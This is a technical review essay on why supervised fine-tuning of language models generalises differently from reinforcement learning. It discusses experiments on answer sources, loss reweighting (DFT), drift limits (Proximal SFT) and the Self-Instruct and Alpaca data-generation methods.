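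For SFT, they took answers to the same problems from two sources. One was Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. The other was the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose answers should be closer to what the base model would write. They began with one correct answer per problem and later matched the total number of answers that RL had used. The average scores on the twelve benchmarks were:

| Source of the SFT answers | About 15,000 answers | About 138,000 answers |
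|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The RL-trained model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

With 15,000 answers from either source, SFT matched RL on mathematics, with averages between 50 and 52. Outside mathematics, SFT did better with answers from the RL-trained model than with answers from the stronger outside model, Qwen3-14B, although all the answers were correct. Using nearly nine times as many answers from Qwen3-14B added less than two points, so a team following the usual practice of copying a stronger model would still have ended up seven points behind RL.

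Hou and colleagues ran SFT for three passes over about 39,000 correct answers, which took nearly as much computation as one pass over the 138,000. The model scored lower outside mathematics than it did after the single pass, so it benefited from seeing different answers and not just from longer training. The researchers suggest that larger sets contain more of the rarer ways to solve a problem.

Their claim that SFT can generalise better than RL is weaker. The best mixture, with 90% of its answers from the RL-trained model, beat RL by 0.6 points, but the standard error of each average is about 0.4, so the difference could easily be chance. These errors also leave out the variation between training runs, because Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5, so it is safer to read both results as a tie.

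Even if SFT only matches RL on new inputs, that weakens the claim that SFT needs negative feedback to generalise. But the successful SFT data came mostly from a model that had learned through RL which answers to avoid. Hou and colleagues had to run RL before they could build their best SFT set, so using it doesn't avoid the work of RL.

### Wrong answers as examples to copy

About 98,000 of the 138,000 answers had the wrong final result. SFT made these wrong answers more likely, which is the opposite of what negative feedback does, but including them still helped. With only the roughly 39,000 correct answers, SFT performed slightly worse than RL outside mathematics, and adding the wrong ones closed that gap.

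Most of the wrong answers had largely correct steps. A solution that sets up the right equations but makes an arithmetic mistake still demonstrates a useful method. Hou and colleagues used two other models to check the steps in samples of 10,000 wrong answers. One model labelled the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of the answers and the other in 82%. Hou and colleagues checked 200 of each model's labels by hand and disagreed with 3 of the first model's and 15 of the second's.

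They also replaced about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones. The average went from 43.7 to 43.4, so the wrong answers seem to have been no worse than correct ones in that role. But this was only about a tenth of the wrong answers, and replacing all 98,000 might have shown a benefit from correctness.

This result probably doesn't extend to safety data. Most of a failed proof can be correct, but clear instructions for making a weapon contain nothing a developer would want an assistant to learn. For ordinary requests, whether the result holds depends on the mistake. A travel plan with one wrong opening time may still be a good example of planning, but a confident answer that gets tax law wrong mainly teaches the model to state false things with confidence.

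### Scores too low to be bad reasoning

MMLU-Pro, one of the twelve benchmarks, has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, so guessing at random would get about 10% right. After SFT on 15,000 answers from Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on a variant, MMLU-Pro+. Losing the ability to reason wouldn't by itself explain scores this low, because a model that couldn't reason could still score higher by guessing.

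More likely, the scoring program couldn't find an answer to mark. Such programs often search for a fixed phrase. A version of the MMLU-Pro settings that a user posted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. Mathematics solutions usually end with the result in a LaTeX box instead. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) gives examples from a related benchmark, where a single model sometimes boxed its answer and sometimes wrote out the text of an option instead of its letter. Long reasoning could have the same effect if the program cut the model off before it reached an answer.

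The other scores fit this explanation. On ARC, PIQA and HEAD-QA, the same SFT model stayed within about five points of the base model. Evaluators usually score those benchmarks by comparing the model's probabilities for the options, so there is no written answer to find. The MMLU-Pro score also depended on the source of the training answers. The model scored 21.3% when 30% of those answers came from Qwen3-14B and 3.8% when half did. Counting the answers that the program couldn't read would show whether the explanation is right.

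These two benchmarks account for about 70% of the difference between RL and SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. Leaving them out changes the averages considerably:

| Model | All twelve benchmarks | Without MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on the 70/30 mixture | 40.1 | 44.5 |
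| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |

On the remaining ten benchmarks, SFT on a stronger model's answers clearly improved the base model, and the mixture almost matched RL with only about 15,000 answers. Some of the effect that Hou and colleagues attribute to the number of answers may therefore come from whether the model gives its answers in a readable form. Dropping benchmarks after seeing the results is a crude correction, and it could hide some real loss of reasoning.

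An answer in the wrong format is still a failure. The RL model had trained on prompts that asked for boxed results, yet it scored 45.7% on MMLU-Pro, so most of its answers there must have been readable. If the test prompt asked for a particular form of answer and the SFT model ignored it, the model had the same fault that Lin and colleagues found in Sokoban, where the model kept using the commands from its training. For someone who wants an assistant to follow instructions, this fault arguably matters more directly than a few points on a science test.

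### What this means for open-ended instructions

Only the comparison by Kirk and colleagues tested SFT and RL on requests like those people make of an assistant, and its SFT model was trained on answers from an older teacher model. A better teacher might have narrowed the difference. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, for training in which a model rather than a person judges the answers. Developers commonly used GPT-3.5 to write the SFT answers and the stronger GPT-4 to judge answers in the next stage. Sharma and colleagues found that nearly all the gain from the feedback stage came from this mismatch, and that simple SFT on GPT-4's answers did better than the existing two-stage recipes. The gain also varied a good deal with the base model, the judge and the evaluation method.

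Their result concerns the overall quality of answers, not the generalisation gap. It seems to conflict with Hou and colleagues' finding that a stronger teacher was the worse source, but the two studies measured different things. A chat assistant that copies GPT-4 practises the kind of work it will later do, while a model that copies Qwen3-14B's mathematics has to apply what it learned to other subjects. A strong teacher may help most when the training requests resemble those the model will later receive.

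The remedies from the checkable tasks only partly carry over. Varied prompts should be the easiest to reproduce, because a good instruction collection already contains thousands of different requests. The danger is greater in narrow datasets, where every example has the same standing instruction or form of answer. Filtering is harder because no program can check a letter of condolence, whereas Lin and colleagues could discard every solution that failed to make 24. Developers therefore have to rely on people or a reward model to choose which answers the assistant will copy.

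For open-ended requests, the evidence that SFT generalises less well than RLHF is modest. RLHF gave better answers than SFT on both familiar and unfamiliar requests, but it generalised clearly better only on instructions with several dependent steps. That finding comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, with GPT-4 as the judge. None of these experiments measured whether a model refuses new kinds of harmful request.

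## Why would copying fixed answers carry over poorly?

Researchers have offered four main explanations. SFT gives a model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Its loss may give too much weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability. Training on answers the model did not write may weaken its existing abilities. And learning to judge answers may be easier than learning to write them, which would favour RL. The third explanation has the best experimental support, although it explains lost skills better than a failure to gain new ones. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics, puzzles and similar tasks, with only a few tests on ordinary instructions.

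### Errors that build on each other

During SFT, the model only continues good text, but in use it continues from tokens it generated. Suppose someone asks for a soup recipe for four and the model writes "serves six" in the first line. The training examples contain no recipes that open with the wrong number of servings, so they don't show whether to correct the mistake or carry on with quantities for six. Because the text is now unlike any the model trained on, another mistake becomes more likely.

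If a model makes an error on 1% of tokens, and errors are independent, the chance that a 200-token answer contains no errors is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. This is the chance of a good answer if a single error spoils it. The number of bad tokens depends on whether the model can recover. If it recovers at once from every error, a 200-token answer contains two bad tokens on average. If every token from the first error onwards is bad, the average is 114.

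Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved a general version of this in 2010 for any program trained by behaviour cloning on an expert's demonstrations. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). Suppose also that the copy departs from the expert with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in a situation the expert would have reached. Then

J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + εT²

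where J is the expected total cost. The chance that the first departure comes at any particular step is at most ε, and no more than T steps can go wrong after that. Adding this up over the T possible steps gives εT². With ε = 0.001, the bound allows 40 extra bad steps in a task of 200 steps and 160 in a task of 400. A copy that always recovered at once would add only 0.2 and 0.4.

The usual remedy in robotics is to let the learner act and have the expert show what to do in whatever situation it reaches. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites a 2011 result that learning this way can work better than learning from recorded demonstrations, even with the same expert. RL has a similar advantage because the model trains on its own answers, including those that start badly.

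But the bound describes the worst case. In text, a token that differs from the example is often just another good way to continue, and a model can correct a mistake a sentence later. The explanation also predicts trouble with long answers rather than with new kinds of input. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, SFT matched RL on mathematics, where solutions are long, but did worse than RL on other subjects. Compounding errors can account for that only if the model also makes more errors per token on unfamiliar subjects, which would need a separate explanation.

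Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, is an even clearer exception. Lin and colleagues trained their answer-only models on 3,981 single moves. Each prompt described the current position and each answer was one command, so errors had almost no room to build up within an answer. The models still scored zero when the commands had new names.

### Too much weight on unlikely answers

The next explanation comes from writing SFT as a kind of RL. Policy gradient methods, the usual RL algorithms for language models, adjust a model's parameters in the direction

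E_{y∼π}[ r(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the change in the parameters that most quickly raises the log-probability of that answer. E_{y∼π} means the average over answers sampled from the model itself.

SFT moves the parameters in the direction ∇ log π(y* | x), where y* is the example answer. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, turned this into an average over the model's own answers too. They wrote it as a sum over all possible answers in which only y* counts, and then multiplied and divided each term by π(y | x):

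∇ log π(y* | x) = Σ_y 1[y = y*] ∇ log π(y | x)

= Σ_y π(y | x) · (1[y = y*] / π(y | x)) · ∇ log π(y | x)

= E_{y∼π}[ (1 / π(y | x)) · 1[y = y*] · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

1[y = y*] equals 1 for the example answer and 0 for any other. In this form, SFT is RL with a reward of 1 for reproducing the example exactly, 0 otherwise, and an extra weight of 1/π(y | x). An example with probability 0.01 gets a weight of 100, and one with probability 0.5 gets a weight of 2. Wu and colleagues argue that the large weights make training unstable and lead the model to overfit rare examples.

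The algebra is correct, but it doesn't show that the weights do harm. A model would sample an answer with probability 0.01 only once in 100 attempts on average, so a weight of 100 makes that example count once, like every other example. For a single token, the difference in effect is also smaller than the difference in weights. A model computes a raw score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the example token has probability p, the SFT loss pushes its logit up by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The push at p = 0.01 is therefore about twice the push at p = 0.5, although the weight is 50 times as large.

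Wu and colleagues' correction, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability:

L_DFT = −Σ sg(π(y_t | x, y_<t)) log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

The sg, for "stop gradient", means that training treats the multiplier as a constant. DFT takes only one changed line of code, and the push on the logit becomes p(1 − p):

| Probability of the example token | Push under SFT | Push under DFT |
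|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

DFT therefore almost ignores tokens that the model finds very unlikely and learns most from those it is undecided about.

DFT worked well in mathematics. Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, SFT lowered its score from 15.9 to 12.6, while DFT raised it to 27.1. DFT beat SFT at all four learning rates tested, so a badly chosen learning rate probably doesn't explain the difference. Data quality also mattered, as SFT reached 29.2 and DFT 38.2 with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model.

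These tests are harder than the training problems but cover the same subject. A better test of generalisation was to train on 10,000 highly rated answers from UltraFeedback, a general instruction dataset, and evaluate on programming tasks. On HumanEval, a Python benchmark, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 62.2% of the problems before fine-tuning, 54.9% after SFT and 67.7% after DFT.

DFT's success is weaker evidence for the derivation than it seems. The derivation concerns the probability of a whole answer, but when Wu and colleagues used that probability as the multiplier, the Qwen model's average was 15.8, about where it had started. Whole-answer probabilities are so small that multiplying by them left almost nothing to learn from. DFT uses each token's probability as a practical substitute, and they suggest it may work for another reason, such as ignoring noise in the examples. In their tests,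 SFT raised the probabilities of nearly all tokens, whereas DFT raised some and lowered others. The tokens that ended up least probable were mostly punctuation and common words like "the" and "let".

DFT can also be worse than SFT at teaching new facts. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions from real users, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Wu and colleagues explain that DFT reinforces answers the model already gives a high probability, so they recommend ordinary SFT for teaching new facts. They didn't test refusals, but the same problem could arise there, because safety training often has to teach answers that the base model is unlikely to give. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, DFT pushes that probability up about a hundredth as hard as SFT does.

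*Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea from tokens to whole examples. The method compares each example answer's average loss per token with that of the other answers in the same training batch. Answers with average or lower loss keep their full weight. An answer with a loss one standard deviation above the average gets a weight of 0.37, and at two standard deviations the weight falls to 0.14. Later in training, the method replaces a few of the least likely answers with the model's own. The published procedure does not check whether the replacements are correct.

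Their measurements support part of the theory. Update size varied about four times as much for the answers the model found least likely as for those it found most likely. On the mathematics benchmarks, the new method beat DFT for all five models. For example, it raised the average for Llama 3.1 8B from 11.0 to 12.7. However, three of the five published averages don't match the scores they summarise. The scores for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B average 36.7, but the published average is 33.4. The SFT and DFT scores are also identical to Wu and colleagues' to the second decimal place, so Zhou, Sheng and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the comparison. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain.

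### Drift from the starting model

A model can learn the same task in different ways, and some change it more than others. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_y P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

It is zero when P and Q are the same, and it grows as P gives more probability to answers that are rare under Q.

Suppose a model gives probability 0.4 to a correct answer in plain sentences, 0.1 to an equally correct answer in a table, and 0.5 to wrong answers. One way to make it always right is to remove the wrong answers and scale up the other two in proportion, to 0.8 and 0.2. The new model's KL divergence from the original is 0.69. If SFT instead uses answers from a teacher that always writes tables, it moves the table's probability towards 1 and the divergence towards 2.30, a much larger change for the same gain in correctness.

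Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under simplifying conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-right model that is closest, in this sense, to the starting model. RL can only strengthen answers that the model already produces, so it isn't pushed towards a distant style. They call this tendency RL's razor.

To test whether the distance matters, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model that could already follow instructions, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. They tried dozens of settings for SFT and RL and compared the best results of each. RL improved the new task while the model's average on six older benchmarks, including IFEval, hardly changed. With SFT, the model reached similar scores on the new task only by losing older abilities, and the loss was sharpest after the mathematics training.

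Running RL to completion many times takes a lot of compute, so they looked for the cause in a much smaller system. They trained a simple network to name any digit with the same parity as a handwritten one, so any even digit was a correct answer for a picture of a 4. They had also taught the network to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of that it forgot. The KL divergence on the digit task predicted the forgetting almost perfectly (R² = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit), whatever the training method. The change in the network's weights was a much weaker predictor, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71.

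The best predictor of forgetting was KL(old ‖ new), while the proof concerns KL(new ‖ old). The two generally differ, although KL(new ‖ old) also predicted forgetting well in the small network, with R² of 0.93. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task should damage older abilities.

To separate the effect of using the model's own answers from that of negative feedback, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

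| Method | Source of the answers | Pushes bad answers down? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a standard RL algorithm | the model itself | yes | little |
| 1–0 Reinforce | the model itself | no | little |
| SimPO | outside sources | yes | much |
| SFT | outside sources | no | much |

1–0 Reinforce is effectively SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled throughout training. It did about as well as full RL, so using the model's own answers seems to have mattered more than negative feedback. Lai and colleagues concluded the opposite in 2025 and credited the negative examples. The table covers one task and one 3-billion-parameter model, and SimPO's bad answers came from an outside model. Training a model against mistakes it wouldn't have made anyway may teach it little, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from negative feedback on a model's own mistakes.

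These results indicate that the problem comes from the data rather than the SFT loss. In the digit task, SFT preserved the clothing skill better than RL did when Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the network's existing outputs. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL, much as Hou and colleagues found in mathematics.

The older benchmarks were out of distribution, but the model could already do these tasks before fine-tuning, so the experiments measured forgetting. A model that forgot nothing could still be unable to apply what it learned in chemistry to physics.

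### Limiting each update

If drift is the problem, developers could keep the same example answers and restrict how far each update moves the model. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrowed a way to do this from PPO, a widely used RL algorithm. They keep a recent copy of the model and compare each example token's probability under the current model with its probability under the copy:

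ρ_t = π(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_old(y_t | x, y_<t)

Training maximises the average of min(ρ_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)), where "clip" keeps the ratio ρ_t between the two limits. The setting ε is usually 0.28, so a token stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 28%. For example, a token that starts at 0.10 stops contributing at about 0.128. In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced the old copy with the current model every eight steps, after which the token's probability could rise by another 28%. It would need at least nine such rounds to rise from 0.10 to 0.80.

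They trained two instruction-following models on long mathematical solutions and compared the results with ordinary SFT and with SFT plus a penalty on KL divergence. The scores were:

| Model | Six mathematics benchmarks | Seven other benchmarks | IFEval, one of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before training | 38.0 | 59.9 | 73.9 |
| with SFT | 48.0 | 57.9 | 54.4 |
| with SFT and KL penalty | 47.1 | 57.4 | 55.4 |
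| with Proximal SFT | 47.0 | 61.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 20.1 | 52.7 | 78.1 |
| with SFT | 36.8 | 50.5 | 33.5 |
| with SFT and KL penalty | 34.5 | 49.3 | 34.2 |
| with Proximal SFT | 35.9 | 59.3 | 69.8 |

Proximal SFT lost about one point in mathematics but kept most of the models' ability to follow exact instructions, which SFT badly damaged. Much of the overall difference comes from IFEval. Without it, the Qwen model averages 57.5 before training, 58.5 after SFT and 59.3 after Proximal SFT, so SFT slightly improved it on the other six benchmarks. SFT also improved the Llama model on those six, though less than Proximal SFT did.

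Some of the IFEval loss may come from the test's limit on answer length. Zhu and colleagues allowed answers of up to 10,240 tokens on the other benchmarks but only 4,096 on IFEval. A model that had learned to reason at length could have reached the limit before writing the part that IFEval checks.

Later RL didn't repair the loss, whatever its cause. After RL on more mathematics, the Qwen model that had started with SFT scored 53.9 on IFEval, while the one that had started with Proximal SFT scored 73.7. Switching from ordinary SFT to Proximal SFT gave the best mathematics scores but left IFEval at 55.1 for Qwen and 33.1 for Llama, so the limit has to apply from the beginning.

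In a smaller experiment on general instruction data, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter base model on the preferred answers in UltraFeedback, using either SFT or Proximal SFT, then applied direct preference optimisation. The Proximal SFT model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, was lower than the SFT model's before the second stage (11.4% against 17.9%) but higher after it (36.4% against 26.5%). They attribute this to the Proximal SFT model's more varied answers, which gave the second stage more room to improve it. For everyday instructions, limiting drift seems to have made the model a better starting point for further training, but not a better assistant straight away.

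The KL penalty is the most direct way to limit drift, so its failure in the table counts against the drift explanation, though the penalty may have been too weak. Lin and colleagues had noticed that SFT models used the renamed Sokoban commands early in training but lost this ability later, which looks like drift. They tried several strengths of both a KL penalty and a penalty on changes to the weights. With their strongest KL penalty, the Llama model solved 9%, 44% and 77% of puzzles with three sets of new names, up from zero, but its score on ordinary puzzles fell from 92% to 78%. The same penalty did almost nothing for the Qwen model. In the card game, the penalty lowered the Llama model's score under the training rule from 71% to 10%.

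None of these penalties worked as well as varying the command names in the training prompts. They keep the model close to its starting point, which only slows the loss of behaviour that better data would have preserved.

### When checking is easier than writing

Swamy and colleagues (2025) start *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* by asking why RLHF should ever work better than fitting the assistant directly to people's comparisons of answers, without a reward model or RL. Fitting a reward model can lose information from those comparisons but can't add any, and samples from the assistant contain no new information about what people want.

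In the simplest case, the two routes lead to the same place. RL with a KL penalty of strength β, starting from a model π₀, has an ideal solution in which

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Solving this for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. Every reward model therefore corresponds to an assistant, and vice versa. Suppose two answers are equally probable at first, β is 1, and people prefer answer A to answer B in 75 of 100 comparisons. A reward model that fits these choices scores A about 1.1 points higher, and RL then makes A three times as probable as B. Fitting the assistant directly to the comparisons gives the same ratio. Both methods fit the comparisons by maximising likelihood, which means choosing parameters that make the observed data as probable as possible, and SFT fits example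 answers in the same way.

Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation for RL's advantage is that checking an answer can be much simpler than producing it. For example, checking that the first letters of a six-line poem spell LONDON takes one simple rule, while writing the poem takes planning. A reward model might learn this rule from a modest number of comparisons, and the rule works equally well for BERLIN. RL can then train the assistant on words that nobody wrote examples for. An assistant fitted directly to the same comparisons has to learn how to write such poems from the few it has seen. It could in principle arrive at the same solution, but it needs more data because it has to search among many more possibilities.

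This account fits several of the earlier results. For example, Kirk and colleagues' reward model stayed nearly as accurate on news summaries, and using it to choose among SFT answers beat SFT alone. The account would also explain why SFT can match RL when it copies an RL-trained model. Finding good answers is the hard part, and once RL has found them, another model can learn them by imitation.

But Swamy and colleagues compare two ways to use preference data, which include rejected answers. Ordinary SFT trains only on good answers, so it may do worse simply because it has less information. Their explanation also holds only if the checker is simple and stays accurate as the assistant changes. A program that checks arithmetic meets this condition, but a reward model may not.

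Checking a refusal may be little easier than producing one, because the hard part is deciding whether the request is harmful, and a reward model has to make that decision just as the assistant does. If so, RL would help less with new kinds of harmful request than it does with mathematics, unless it benefits from something else, such as practice on a wider range of prompts.

### Telling the explanations apart

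The four explanations are compatible, and a single fine-tuned model could suffer from all of these problems. They do make different predictions, which developers could test on the same set of instruction pairs:

| Explanation | What it predicts | A remedy that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors build on each other | SFT falls further behind as answers get longer, even on familiar requests, and does well on one-word answers. | Have a teacher continue the model's own partial answers, including flawed ones, and run SFT on the continuations. |
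| Unlikely answers get too much weight | Changing only the weights improves results on unfamiliar tasks, with the same example answers. | Compare DFT with SFT on withheld groups of tasks, including some that need answers the base model finds unlikely. |
| The model drifts from its starting point | Among models that do equally well on the new task, those with the smallest KL divergence do best on everything else. | Compare Proximal SFT, SFT on the model's own answers and ordinary SFT, and measure the KL divergence of each. |
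| Checking is easier than writing | RL's advantage shrinks on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as producing it. | Fit a reward model and an assistant to the same comparisons, then test RL against direct fitting on tasks that are easy and hard to check. |

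## How does Self-Instruct generate training data, and how far does that help?

Training on varied requests helps a model handle unfamiliar ones, but people write requests slowly and tend to think of the same common tasks. In Self-Instruct, a language model writes most of the requests and answers. The method took GPT-3 from barely following instructions to nearly matching an early InstructGPT model, for less than $1,000. Most of the gain probably came from abilities GPT-3 already had. Later methods produced better answers or a wider range of requests, but generating more examples soon stops helping and can make a model worse.

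### Growing a list of tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) started *Self-Instruct* with 175 seed tasks that they and their labmates wrote. Each task has an instruction (such as "Sort the given list ascendingly"), an example input if needed, and the right answer.

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a list of tasks to continue, because it was a base model and they couldn't simply ask it for more. The prompt began "Come up with a series of tasks:", followed by eight numbered instructions and an empty ninth place, and GPT-3 added up to seven more. Six of the eight came from the seed tasks, and the other two came from GPT-3's earlier output, included for variety. They then repeated the process with another random choice of eight.

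Next, GPT-3 sorted the new instructions into classification tasks, which have a small set of possible answers, and other tasks. It did this by continuing another list, this one of 31 examples sorted by hand.

The sorting determined the order in which GPT-3 wrote the rest of the example. For most tasks, it wrote an input and then the answer. For classification tasks, this order produced lopsided data. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences, and a model trained on them could learn to answer "correct" every time. So for these tasks, GPT-3 wrote the answer first, such as "incorrect", and then a sentence to fit it.

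### The filter, worked by hand

Before a new instruction joined the list, a program compared it with every instruction already there. It rejected the new one if any comparison scored 0.7 or more on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording:

ROUGE-L = 2 × LCS / (m + n)

Here m and n are the lengths of the two instructions in words. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the largest number of words that both contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the list already contains "Write a poem about the sea":

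| New instruction | Shared words, in order | ROUGE-L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a story about the sea | write, a, about, the, sea | 10/12 = 0.83 | dropped |
| Write a letter about the war | write, a, about, the | 8/12 = 0.67 | kept |
| Compose verses on the ocean | the | 2/11 = 0.18 | kept |

Because the filter compares only wording, the program drops the story, which is a different task, and keeps the verses, which are the same task in other words. It would also drop "Translate the sentence into German" if the list already had the same instruction for French, because four of the five words match. Keeping paraphrases does less harm than dropping different tasks, since a model also has to handle new wordings of familiar requests. But the number of instructions that pass the filter may greatly overstate the number of different tasks.

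Other rules removed instructions that mentioned images or graphs, which GPT-3 couldn't process, and examples that were duplicates, too long or too short. They also removed answers that just repeated the input. None of the rules checked whether an answer was correct.

### What GPT-3 produced and what it learned

The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked 200 examples, each from a different instruction. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of them, the input was suitable in 79%, and the answer was correct in only 58%. All three were right in 54%. In one failure, the instruction was "What is your salary?" and the answer was Python code that returned a variable called "salary".

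Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on all the examples, including those with mistakes. They varied the layout of the prompts, for example by sometimes leaving out the label "Input:", so that the model wouldn't depend on one format. Generating the data cost about $600 and the fine-tuning cost $338.

They then tested the model on 119 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, without worked examples in the prompt. The score was the ROUGE-L between the model's answer and a reference answer, multiplied by 100:

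| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 after SFT on T0's data, made from existing research datasets | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 after Self-Instruct | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 after SFT on Super-NaturalInstructions' training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 after Self-Instruct and then those training tasks | 51.6 |

The 33-point gain overstates how much GPT-3 learned. Before fine-tuning, it often repeated itself and failed to stop, which sharply lowers ROUGE-L scores. If the reference answer is "positive", a model that writes only that word scores 100, while one that adds 49 other words scores 2/51, or about 4 out of 100. T5-LM, a base model one-sixteenth the size of GPT-3, scored 25.7 without fine-tuning, so GPT-3's 6.8 is unlikely to reflect its real ability.

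InstructGPT-001 was also a modest baseline, because OpenAI had trained this early version by SFT on human demonstrations, without RLHF. The result suggests that generated examples can nearly replace human ones for SFT, but not that they can replace RLHF.

The research tasks leaned towards classification, so Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 instructions based on everyday uses such as email, social media and programming. Two of them graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The model trained on Self-Instruct data did much better than models fine-tuned on either of the two research collections, and its share of acceptable answers was only five percentage points below InstructGPT-001's. This is better evidence of useful generalisation, but people from the same team wrote the seed tasks and the test and graded the answers, so their shared idea of what users want may have favoured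 Self-Instruct.

### Why flawed answers still helped

Wang and colleagues point out that most of the flawed answers had the right format or were partly correct. Suppose GPT-3 generates the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and answers "Sydney". The answer is wrong, but it still teaches the model to answer such questions with a city name and then an end marker, which a base model that rambles needs to learn. The wrong solutions in the mathematics experiment by Hou and colleagues helped in a similar way, because most of their steps were sound.

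The prompts offer another explanation. When GPT-3 wrote its answers, its prompts included worked examples from other tasks, which showed it what an answer should look like. Wang and colleagues left these examples out during fine-tuning, so GPT-3 learned to do by default what had previously required a long prompt, without needing new knowledge. Because GPT-3 had written the answers itself, training on them should have kept it close to the original model and limited the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues observed with outside data.

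But the mistakes did hurt performance. Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs, had DaVinci003 rewrite all the answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 again. Its results on the 252 everyday instructions improved by 10%. Going beyond about 16,000 instructions with answers of the original quality added almost nothing, and on Super-NaturalInstructions the gains levelled off after a few hundred. Better answers therefore helped more than tripling the number of instructions. The rewritten answers may also have been clearer or fuller, so correctness may not explain the whole improvement.

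Generating tasks from a base model also limits which ones appear, because GPT-3 seldom writes requests to which it assigns low probability. This is a serious limit on a method meant to widen coverage. Wang and colleagues expected most of the benefit to go to tasks common in pretraining text, leaving the fine-tuned model brittle on unusual or creative ones.

### Different sources of requests and answers

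Later methods changed where the requests or the answers come from. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger model to write both. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced SELF-ALIGN, which gives a base model written principles to follow. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used passages from web pages as answers and had a model write matching requests. *Magpie* (2024) obtained requests from a finished assistant without giving it any examples.

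The methods differ in how much they need from people and from other models:

| Method | Material written by people | Model that generates the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | the base model itself |
| Alpaca | seed tasks, as in Self-Instruct | DaVinci003, an RLHF model |
| SELF-ALIGN | 195 seed prompts, 16 principles, 5 worked examples | the base model itself |
| Instruction backtranslation | 3,200 instruction pairs and 502,133 web passages | the base model, after SFT on the pairs |
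| Magpie | no examples, only a chat template | a finished assistant, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

### Copying a stronger model

Taori and colleagues made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on 52,000 examples generated with DaVinci003. They estimated that reproducing it would cost under $600, and in early tests on single requests they found that it behaved much like DaVinci003. The low cost made it look easy to build an assistant by copying a stronger model. However, Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre behind Alpaca, warned that the model lacked adequate safety measures and was not ready for general use.

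*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) concluded that training a model to imitate a proprietary one improves its style, persona and ability to follow instructions, but does much less for its factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble noticing the difference, so early impressions of an imitation model can mislead.

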